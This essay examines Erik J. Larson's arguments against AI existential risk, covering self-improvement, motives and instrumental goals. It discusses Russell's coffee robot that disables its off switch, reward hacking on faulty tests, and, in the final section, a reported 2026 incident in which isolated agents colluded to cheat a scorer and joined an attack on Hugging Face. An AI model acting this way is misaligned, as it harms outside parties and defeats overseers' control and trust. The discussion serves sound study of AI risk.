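# Erik J. Larson on AI existential risk and the AI safety debate

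## Who Larson is and which claims he disputes

Erik J. Larson (born 1971) is an American computer scientist and writer who rejects the idea that artificial intelligence could destroy or overpower humanity by its own action. He thinks the real danger comes from people who misuse powerful AI. He also thinks that seeing AI as a kind of mind is harmful, because it lowers people's opinion of human intelligence and draws research away from new ideas.

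Larson has built language-processing systems, mostly of the generation before today's large neural networks. In the early 2000s he worked at Cycorp, home of the Cyc project, where staff have spent decades writing common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he applied that knowledge to network security. He earned a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009, with a dissertation that combined philosophy, linguistics and computer science. According to the encyclopedia entry *Erik J. Larson*, he then started two companies with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Knexient, which he founded in 2009, used his classification algorithm to process text documents. Influence Networks, which he co-founded later, used another of his algorithms to rank colleges and universities from material on the web.

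Harvard University Press published Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* on 6 April 2021. Its endorsers included the investor Peter Thiel and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a large nonprofit laboratory. The Thiel Foundation later gave Larson a two-year grant to work on a second book. In August 2023 he began *Colligo*, a newsletter on the limits of AI and of a culture organised around data. Reletter's directory page for *Colligo* shows 159 issues and lists Larson as a fellow at both the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture at the University of Virginia and the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design.

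The second book is *Augmented Human Intelligence*, which Larson wrote with the venture investor Chee-We Ng. MIT Press announced it for 27 October 2026, but it does not seem to be out, since at least one bookseller now dates it to 11 May 2027 and has no copies to sell. The publisher's description does not mention extinction or machine takeover, and it mentions superintelligence only as the wrong goal. Larson and Ng want engineers to build systems that support human judgement instead of autonomous agents that replace it. A blurb is thin evidence, but it suggests that Larson still sees superintelligence as a distraction from better engineering.

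### The thesis on abduction

Larson bases his case on a distinction from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who sorted inference into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, and its conclusion is certain if the premises are true. Induction infers a general rule from observed cases. Someone who has seen a thousand swans, all of them white, might conclude that all swans are white. That conclusion is reasonable but false, since Dutch sailors found black swans in Western Australia in 1697. Seeing another thousand white swans would have made a European more confident in the rule but no more correct. Larson sees machine learning as induction on an enormous scale. A system fits patterns to past data and extends them to new cases, so it does well where the new cases resemble the old. He expects machine learning to keep improving at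 narrow tasks.

Abduction is inference from a surprising observation to a plausible explanation of it. Suppose a woman leaves her house and finds the street wet. Rain would explain that, but she notices that the roofs of the parked cars are dry, so she guesses that a water main has burst. She could not have deduced this from the wet street, since dozens of things can wet a street, and induction from past wet mornings would have pointed to rain. Larson holds that people make such guesses all the time, in following a conversation as much as in scientific discovery, that no amount of deduction or induction can produce this ability, and that nobody knows how to program it. If he is right, better results on narrow tasks are no sign of progress towards general intelligence. He published the thesis about nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and appears to still hold it, since the description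 of the new book again attributes the abilities of leading models to "statistical induction at scale".

### The argument for existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Many researchers and organisations now work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and many people in this AI safety community take the risk of extinction seriously. They disagree about much, including how likely extinction is, but the usual argument that AI poses this risk has four steps.

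1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible. AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. The common ground for this step is that brains are physical systems, so some other physical system ought to be able to do what brains do. Larson leaves the bare possibility open. He denies that AGI is inevitable, and he denies that present methods lead to it, because they lack abduction.

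2. An AGI may improve itself. Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AGI could do it, and each improved version might do it better than the last. The hypothesis that this would set off a rapid, self-feeding rise in capability goes by the name of "intelligence explosion". At the end of it would stand a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Larson denies this step outright: he thinks machines cannot design better machines.

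3. Its aims may differ from ours. Engineers do not write the aims of a modern AI system line by line. Those aims come out of training, and training may yield aims that the makers did not intend. This is misalignment, and it requires neither hatred nor consciousness. Larson denies that greater intelligence brings motives with it.

4. It could then overpower us. Money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any aim, so an AI might seek them whatever else it was after. Such things are instrumental goals. An AI that pursued them hard enough would come into conflict with people who wanted the same resources or wanted to turn it off, and a superintelligence would probably win. Larson denies this too, since he does not expect a machine to have purposes of its own for which to overpower anyone.

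Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome, described the last step of the argument on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025). He said that most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that most transformations of the world would kill us because humans can live only within a narrow range of conditions. He asked listeners to imagine AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, copy themselves, never sleep, and build their own infrastructure and technology to pursue a goal nobody wanted. Human extinction, on his account, would then be the most likely result. When Soares added that such AIs never need to eat, the host, Nate Hagens, objected that they need electricity. The objection is fair, because the AIs would depend on power stations and the people who run them unless they became able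 to build their own infrastructure.

The argument for existential risk from AI could survive even if Larson is right about self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would make the danger sudden, but companies might also reach superintelligence through ordinary research directed by people, or a very large number of AGIs might be enough to pose the danger without any of them being superintelligent. To refute the whole argument, Larson needs either his claim that present methods do not lead to AGI or his claim about motives.

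The claim about motives does not rule out every route to catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that artificial superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. Many people find a rogue AI implausible, he writes, and then mistakenly dismiss existential risk as a whole. The danger he describes includes misuse, in which people use a working AI system to do harm. Larson accepts that misuse is a real danger, so he would disagree with someone like Nielsen mostly about how capable AI can become, and very little about whether machines have motives.

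### The two public statements of 2023

The argument reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023 through two short documents. Larson considers attention of this kind wasted.

The earlier of them is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said the pause should be public and verifiable. If the laboratories could not agree on this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories did not want AI development in general to stop.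 They also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

The letter gives a mixture of reasons. It lists propaganda and job losses first, then nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and loss of control over civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the main text. The references are also mixed, and include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding work of the extinction debate, and a paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who criticise AI on quite different grounds.

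Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures. VentureBeat also named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who, like Larson, has long doubted that deep learning alone leads to general intelligence. Marcus's signature suggests that not everyone who signed believed in machine takeover. A person could sign out of concern about propaganda or the race between companies. Critics told VentureBeat that a pause was unrealistic and that the letter stirred up alarm about hypothetical dangers and drew attention away from actual ones. The second criticism is close to Larson's own.

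The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023, leaves much less room for interpretation. It consists of a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, a law or a research programme. The center, a nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice the concern and to show how many shared it. Its staff checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

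According to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed the statement on the day of its release. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to found modern neural-network research, headed the list. The heads of three leading laboratories signed: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI together. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress.

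These names make it hard to call the fear of extinction a fringe opinion, but they do not settle whether the fear is justified. Signing one sentence does not show which version of the argument a signatory accepts or how probable they think it is. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The call has more than 134,000 signatures.

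### Larson's statements on risk, 2015 to 2026

Larson was writing against the fear of superintelligence well before these documents. In 2015, as a reviewer for Inside Story recalls, such fears were at fever pitch, and Larson replied that the hype was overblown and could do real harm. His main statements on the dangers of AI, or on the beliefs behind the fear of it, are these:

- 14 May 2015: the essay *Questioning the Hype About Artificial Intelligence*, in *The Atlantic*.
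- 31 March 2021: an interview on the *Lawfare* podcast about his forthcoming book.
- 6 April 2021: *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*.
- December 2021: the podcast interview Mind Matters News' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021).
- 30 September 2022: an interview with the magazine *Current Affairs*, under a headline that told readers not to worry about superintelligent AI destroying the world but added that AI "Is Still Scary".
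- 23 October 2023: "ChatGPT and the End of AI", a conversation on the science writer John Horgan's podcast at the Stevens Institute of Technology.
- 6 March 2024: "AI Myths", an interview on *El Podcast*.
- 2 August 2025: "Mindless Machines, Mindless Myths", a review of Robert Skidelsky's *Mindless* in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*.
- 31 October 2025: "The Return of the Luddites", a review of *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in the same journal.
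- 2026: "Language Models Are a Roadblock to Democracy", a Colligo essay on private companies' control over what people can ask and learn.

Larson also discussed abduction and self-improving machines with the podcaster Moritz, in *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*.

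## Why he thinks machines cannot improve themselves into superintelligence

The idea that AI could improve itself into a superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. He proposed the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper quoted by Gizmodo. According to Shortform's summary of Larson's book, Larson objects that nobody has described a mechanism by which an intelligent machine would begin to improve itself. He supports this objection with two arguments, one about predicting inventions and one about making them. He presented both to the podcaster Moritz in 2023.

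### The wheel argument

Larson takes this argument from Karl Popper, by way of *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre's book of moral philosophy. Picture someone who, a year before the invention of the wheel, wants to predict it. She has to say what people will invent. But once she can describe a wheel she has the wheel, and the invention has happened a year early. In steps:

1. To predict an invention, you must know what the invention is.
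2. If you know what it is, you already have it.
3. So nobody can predict an invention before someone has made it.
4. AGI depends on an invention that nobody has made.
5. So nobody can say when AGI will arrive, or whether it will.

On the fourth step, Larson says in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that general intelligence will probably need a major scientific breakthrough, and that nobody has the slightest idea what it would look like. He told Moritz that AGI might take 30 years or 300, or never come, and that anyone who puts a number on it is dealing in myth and religion.

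Step 2 works for the wheel because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it, but this is true of few inventions. People knew for centuries what a flying machine would do, and could sensibly argue about when someone would build one, without knowing how to build it. Forecasters can also follow a trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. He was about right, even though nobody had designs for the chips of 1975 when he made the prediction.

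Step 4 is doubtful too, at least if an invention has to be something its inventors understand. Larson said that either we have AGI and know how it works, or we don't have it. He allows that one can extrapolate from GPT-4 to a GPT-4.5, but not to a generally intelligent machine, because nobody has the blueprint for one. But we might have AGI without knowing how it works. OpenAI's engineers had no theory of conversation, and no blueprint for it, when they trained ChatGPT. They had a training method, a great deal of text and many computers, and the ability to converse came out of the training.

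Even if the wheel argument works, it counts against both the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who proposed 2029 as the year when computers would match people, and anyone who is confident that AGI is far off. In Farsight's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, Larson recalled thinking in 2005 that AGI could not arrive within 20 years without a major breakthrough that nobody could anticipate. He was right to add the condition, since on his own argument such a breakthrough could come at any time. An admiring reviewer in Mind Matters (2021) is less careful, crediting Larson with showing that AI research goes on in places where the keys to AGI "simply cannot exist". Nobody can rule out those places without knowing what the invention is. To show that AGI is distant, Larson needs his thesis on abduction, and the wheel argument adds nothing to it.

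He has conceded some of this. He told Moritz that ChatGPT, an advance in his own specialty of language processing, was a surprise which "we didn't see coming". He added "never say never", though he did not expect a self-improving machine any time soon. In the Farsight interview, held after the summer of 2022, he had listed real conversation as one of the two great unsolved problems of AI, and said that a language model would not understand the difference between a man riding a horse and a horse riding a man. By 2023 he expected "really realistic dialogue" between people and machines and compared it to solving the Turing test.

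Larson has also made predictions that are in tension with his own argument. He wrote in the book that the models "are saturating", meaning that more data was no longer improving them much. Two years later he took remarks by Sam Altman as a sign that the text and the computers would run out. Forecasts of slow progress have done badly since then. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

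Larson could fairly reply that he would expect bad forecasts, and test scores are easier to forecast than the arrival of AGI. But people who knew the field made smaller errors. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction on other subjects, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better, though they also expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Knowledge of the field should not have helped if nobody could know anything about what was coming.

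### The blueprint argument

Larson's second argument, unlike the first, would rule out an intelligence explosion if it worked. He credits it to John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers still follow, and dates it to 1950.

1. A machine can build on purpose only what it has a design for.
2. A machine cannot think up a design, so someone has to put the design in.
3. To build a machine better than itself, it would therefore need the better design inside it already.
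4. So no machine can plan its own improvement. It could improve only by pure chance.

Von Neumann described something like this in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, but only as an assumption people are tempted to make. On that assumption, if automaton A can produce automaton B, then A must in some way "have contained a complete description of B", so each machine should be simpler than its maker. He immediately added that this was "in clear contradiction with the most obvious things that go on in nature". Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and complexity has increased over long periods of evolution.

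The lecture then explains how a machine could escape the rule. Von Neumann imagined three devices floating among a large supply of loose parts. The first is a builder, which reads an instruction and assembles whatever machine it describes. The second is a copier, which duplicates any instruction. The third is a controller, which has the builder make the machine and the copier duplicate the instruction, then puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. If the three are joined and given an instruction that describes the combined machine, they will build another like it, with the same instruction inside. There is no regress, because the instruction does not have to contain a description of itself. The machine reads it once as a plan, then copies it without having to interpret it.

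Von Neumann added that the instruction can also describe some further device, which the machine will then produce along with its copy. A random change to that part of the instruction passes to all later generations, as a mutation does. He concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can make only simpler machines, and that above this level they can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". This is nearly the opposite of the view Larson has cited him for. Von Neumann went further in lectures soon afterwards. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that above the critical size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more capable than itself.

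Larson's reading has some basis. Von Neumann's builder works from an instruction, a more complex product needs a longer instruction, and in his scheme new instructions come from random change. He did not settle whether machines would keep getting more complex. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) quotes the question as he left it: can construction by automata "progress from simpler types to increasingly complicated types"? *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, says only that his designs had the potential to evolve in that way. By complexity he meant how involved a machine's operations could be, and he admitted that he had no exact definition. Von Neumann therefore showed that the premise about descriptions gives no reason to think an AI cannot make itself more intelligent, but he did not prove that it can.

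Larson's exception for chance also covers much more than he suggests. Random variation and the survival of what worked produced the human brain, though none of our ancestors contained a design for one. Larson told Farsight that since nature did this, people should eventually be able to do it too.

Larson pressed the point by asking whether Moritz could make a more intelligent copy of himself, and Moritz tentatively suggested genetic engineering. But people invent things without already having the design, so the need for a design in advance can't be what stops a machine. Larson must therefore mean that machines in particular cannot think up designs. The reason he gave Moritz, that the machine will not think of it "because it's a machine", assumes what he set out to show.

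### Finding a design by search

A machine without a design can still search for one, but it needs a rule for producing variations and a test for telling which are better.

A program can sort numbers the way many people sort a hand of cards, taking each one in turn and moving it left past every larger one. Given the numbers from 8 down to 1, this routine makes 28 comparisons. A second program can change the routine at random by adding rough early passes that sort only numbers a fixed number of places apart. It keeps a change if the list still comes out in order and the routine makes fewer comparisons.

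Suppose the program first tries a rough pass at a distance of four. The total falls to 20, so the program keeps the change. It then adds a pass at a distance of two, but the total rises to 22, so it drops that pass. Next it tries a distance of three instead of four, and the total falls to 16. The program's author chose the kinds of change and the test, but did not need to know that three would beat four, and the program did not contain that fact until it ran.

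The author has to choose the test well. A routine that reversed the list would pass this test without making any comparisons, but it would be useless on almost any other list. The better sorting routine is also no better at finding sorting routines, whereas an intelligence explosion would require the system being improved to be the one making the improvements.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches in this way but uses a language model instead of blind changes. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, the system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. The language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator that the user normally supplies scores the results, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker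 Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. It also sped up a piece of the code used to train Gemini, the language model inside AlphaEvolve, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

So an AI system has helped slightly to produce its own successor, but this is far from an intelligence explosion. Shorter training makes the next model cheaper but not, by itself, more intelligent, and halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

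The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is closer to what Good had in mind. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could build one before there were capable language-model agents. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) tests rewrites instead of proving that they will help. Each of its coding agents is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and tells it how to work. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, has them rewrite their own code, and tests the results on programming tasks. It keeps a varied archive instead of only the current best, since a mediocre version may lead to a good one later. The best agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems,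 and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

Rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving agents, which makes the process partly self-reinforcing. But the language model inside the agents stayed the same, and the system could not alter the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* lists two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descent is. It can therefore favour an agent whose descendants do well over one that only scores well itself.

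Zhang and colleagues still find that no system in use has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. They write that most self-improving loops level off quickly and that language models correct their own reasoning poorly without outside feedback. Training each generation on the last one's output can even make the models worse. They suspect that a system would cross a threshold, like von Neumann's, once it had an adequate description of its own workings and could act on it. This hypothesis rests partly on analogy. It again requires a kind of blueprint, but a blueprint of the existing machine is a much weaker requirement than a blueprint of the better one.

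### Novelty and the mathematics of 2026

Larson could accept all of this for adjustments to code but deny that it extends to real invention. Induction, he told Farsight, "can't handle novelty because it's based on prior observation". Mathematics is a good test of that claim, and he has used it himself to explain what he thinks machines lack. On the Mind Matters News podcast, he recalled that Turing had once distinguished a mathematician's insight, the sense of which parts of a system are interesting, from the ingenuity of working out a proof. Larson faulted him for later dropping the distinction and treating intelligence as problem-solving.

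In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month, along with a computer-checked version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was resolved in November, also with the help of AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying enough cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

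Larson's book suggests a reply. He argues that systems succeed at Go because its rules make the game a closed world, where the best moves are the ones that have most often led to wins. Mathematics also has fixed rules, and a proof checker can verify at once whether an attempt has worked. But a proof that nobody has given before has no record of past success, so Larson's claim that AI cannot handle novelty is false as he stated it.

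A narrower version of Larson's claim might still be true. AI handles novelty very well when it has a quick and reliable test of success, but the proofs do not show that it does as well without one. People also posed these problems, so the results are weaker evidence that AI has insight in Turing's early sense, the ability to judge which questions deserve an answer. Some AI research has a quick test, such as whether code runs faster, but researchers may have to train a large model for weeks to learn whether a new method makes it more capable.

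### The people in the loop

Larson's best reply to the recent evidence is that people still set the goals and supervise the work. AlphaEvolve supports this. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), its users have to write a problem statement and usually a simple first program. Experts then spent many months learning which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. Der Spiegel (2026) reports similar human involvement in AI development. Yang, whom it quotes, says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, whereas people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Anthropic's developers have AI write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems, but must check it line by line because it too often does not work.

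This is a good reason to deny that an intelligence explosion has begun. It gives little support to the blueprint argument, because a supervisor who sets a goal and checks the result has not supplied the design. For example, the mathematicians who posed the local smoothing conjecture did not have the proof.

The human share is also shrinking. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The exact figure deserves some caution, since the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and people supervised the work, but the change is large for six months.

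If AI did a fraction *p* of the work instantly, and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast with *p* at 26%, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%. The formula is crude, because Anthropic estimated who led the work, not how many hours it took, and Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. But it suggests that even a small amount of research that only people can do would hold back an intelligence explosion, and that most of the acceleration would come late, as AI became able to do the last of that work.

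## Why he thinks a smarter machine would not turn against people

Larson thinks a superintelligence would have no motives, so he would not expect it to attack anyone, even if he is wrong about self-improvement or companies reach superintelligence without it. He made this argument in March 2024 to Jesse Wright, the host of El Podcast. Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen* prints the main passages.

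### The calculator argument

People who fear superintelligence, Larson told Wright, assume that "once you get smart enough, you also become alive". His counterexample is a calculator. Nobody can beat it at arithmetic, but it has no feelings about how people treat it. In steps:

1. The fear of superintelligence assumes that a machine that becomes intelligent enough also becomes alive, and so acquires motives.
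2. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, and it is not alive.
3. So greater ability does not bring life or motives.
4. A machine without motives cannot be misaligned.
5. So a more capable machine is no danger by its own action.

Larson said he would "bet the farm" that a smarter machine would not turn against people. He called the concern with existential risk "wasted energy" and said the real threat was bad actors with powerful machines.

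The calculator is a poor test of step 3 because, unlike a chess program, it does not choose between actions. A chess program is no more alive than a calculator and has no feelings about losing, but it will defend its king and give up a bishop to win a queen. Its opponent does best to treat it as if it wanted to win. So a machine can lack feelings and still work steadily towards an outcome that a person is trying to prevent. Larson treats life and motives as a single leap, which he does not expect machines to make, but the chess program has something that works like a motive without being alive.

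### His denial that the mind is a machine

Larson thinks the fear of smarter machines began with a mistaken view of human beings. He told Wright that programmers decades ago concentrated on games such as chess and came to model the mind on the computer. People then looked like "bad versions of computers", full of bias and running on old hardware. If a person is just a complicated machine, a more complicated one should eventually overtake us. Larson objects that "we're not machines, we're not computers". He said that people reason differently and, "unlike the tools we use", care how things turn out.

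The calculator argument depends on denying that human beings are machines. If they are, then at least one kind of machine has motives, and the calculator shows only that simple machines lack them. But "we're not computers" is a much weaker claim than "we're not machines". A brain could work differently from a digital computer and still be a physical system whose abilities engineers could reproduce. Larson told Farsight that people should eventually be able to do what nature did in producing human intelligence. If he held that engineers might one day reproduce intelligence but never motives, he would need to explain why nature could produce both and engineers could not.

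Even if people have motives because of something no machine could share, a machine might still pursue goals in some other way, just as aeroplanes fly without being birds.

### Goals without life

Those who fear catastrophe mostly agree with Larson about machine feelings. Stuart Russell, an AI textbook author who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, called the idea of spontaneously evil machine consciousness "just silly" in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). He worries instead that AI may become extremely good at achieving something other than what we want.

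Nick Bostrom takes this point further in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He points out that people too readily credit machines with human drives, as when they complain that a car didn't want to start. A space alien would at least have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

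One of the two theses behind Bostrom's argument for danger is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Larson similarly holds that intelligence does not bring motives with it, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that intelligence does not bring kindness or good sense any more than it brings hatred, so a superintelligence might pursue a worthless goal with enormous skill. He adds that such a system need not contain anything like human beliefs and desires.

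His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will probably seek many of the same instrumental goals. One is survival, since an agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists later. Another is keeping the goal itself, since an agent whose goal changes will stop working toward the old one. An agent can seek these things without valuing them for their own sake.

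The idea came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals will still need careful design to prevent harmful behaviour. He called the harmful tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. In a talk on the same argument, Omohundro (2009) said that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful system towards the same architecture. Larson could object to the part about self-improvement, but Bostrom's version does not need it, since an agent only has to be intelligent enough to see what would help it reach its goals.

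Nate Soares offers a test for goals that doesn't depend on inner life. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he says an AI has wants in a "behaviorist sense" if it keeps turning back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals. A chess program passes this test, but only within the game, and a calculator doesn't pass it at all.

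### The coffee robot

Russell's best-known example is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In his account, the robot reasons that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it must disable its off switch.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot rates each plan only by the chance that the coffee arrives. It succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, the coffee arrives with probability 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it disables the switch first, the delay lowers the 95% to 94%, but nobody can switch it off. So the robot disables the switch, and its survival counts only as a condition for delivering the coffee.

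Greater intelligence makes this problem worse because a less capable robot might never work out that the switch mattered, or how to disable it. But the example depends on its assumptions. If people would probably notice the tampering and take the robot away, its chance of success might fall below 85.5%, and it would leave the switch alone. It would also leave the switch alone if its instructions gave enough weight to obeying people. The example shows how a harmless goal can lead an AI to resist, but not that every AI will.

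Russell thinks engineers can avoid the problem by building a robot that is unsure what people want. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that a trip is worth 10 points to its owner and a 20% chance that it would do harm, counted as minus 30 points. If the robot disables its off switch and goes, the expected value is 8 − 6 = 2. If it leaves the switch working, and the owner presses it only when the trip would do harm, the expected value is 8, so the robot does better by letting the owner stop it. The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain that the trip is good, and shrinks if the owner often presses the switch by mistake. Russell wrote in 2016 that solving the safety problem seemed "feasible but not easy".

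Disabling an off switch is still far from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares leads, argues that a machine could go that far out of indifference to people. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a sceptical reply, Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put a skyscraper on an ant heap without wanting to kill the ants. This completely answers Larson's point about feelings, since the builders need no feelings about ants. But the comparison assumes that AI would be as far above us as we are above ants, which Larson also denies.

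### Whether AI has only the aims people give it

Larson does not seem to have argued that AI systems have only the aims people give them, so any harm they do originates with a person. That would be a better argument, and he could fall back on it. The closest he came with Wright was to say that people care how things turn out and tools do not, which leaves open where a system's aims come from.

The better argument would still not show that AI is safe. Russell (2019) accepts its premise that machines "have no objectives of their own, we give them objectives", but regards this as the source of the danger. The coffee robot has exactly the aim its owner gave it, but the owner also wanted a working off switch and did not think to say so.

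The premise is also doubtful, because a modern AI system gets its aims from training. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its behaviour scores better, and the score depends only on what the system does, not why. Suppose engineers want a coding agent to write working programs, and they reward it whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that aims only to pass the tests will score just as well as one that aims to write working programs, and if some tests are faulty, it may score better by exploiting the faults. Training can therefore favour an aim that nobody wanted.

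Yudkowsky and Soares give a much stronger version of this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes and attacks, they deny that there will be any simple, predictable relationship between what programmers think they are ordering and the motives an AI develops. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The coding example supports the first claim but falls far short of supporting the second, because an agent that games its tests has an aim very close to the one its makers intended.

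### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

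The agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check, so the simple cheat would have worked. The agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

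This is strong evidence against the calculator argument. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack makes sense as an instrumental goal, a means to a passing score. If Larson predicted that machines would never act on aims that conflict with their makers' wishes, he was wrong. He may well be right if he meant only that machines would never feel anything, but a lack of feeling did not prevent the attack.

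The agents' aims are still unclear. Some of them risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, and a few deliberately ended their own runs to help in this way. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. The behavior also doesn't look much like the coffee robot's fight for survival. Bostrom had allowed for something like it in 2012, when he wrote that software agents might place little value on preserving any particular copy of themselves, since their goals could continue in others.

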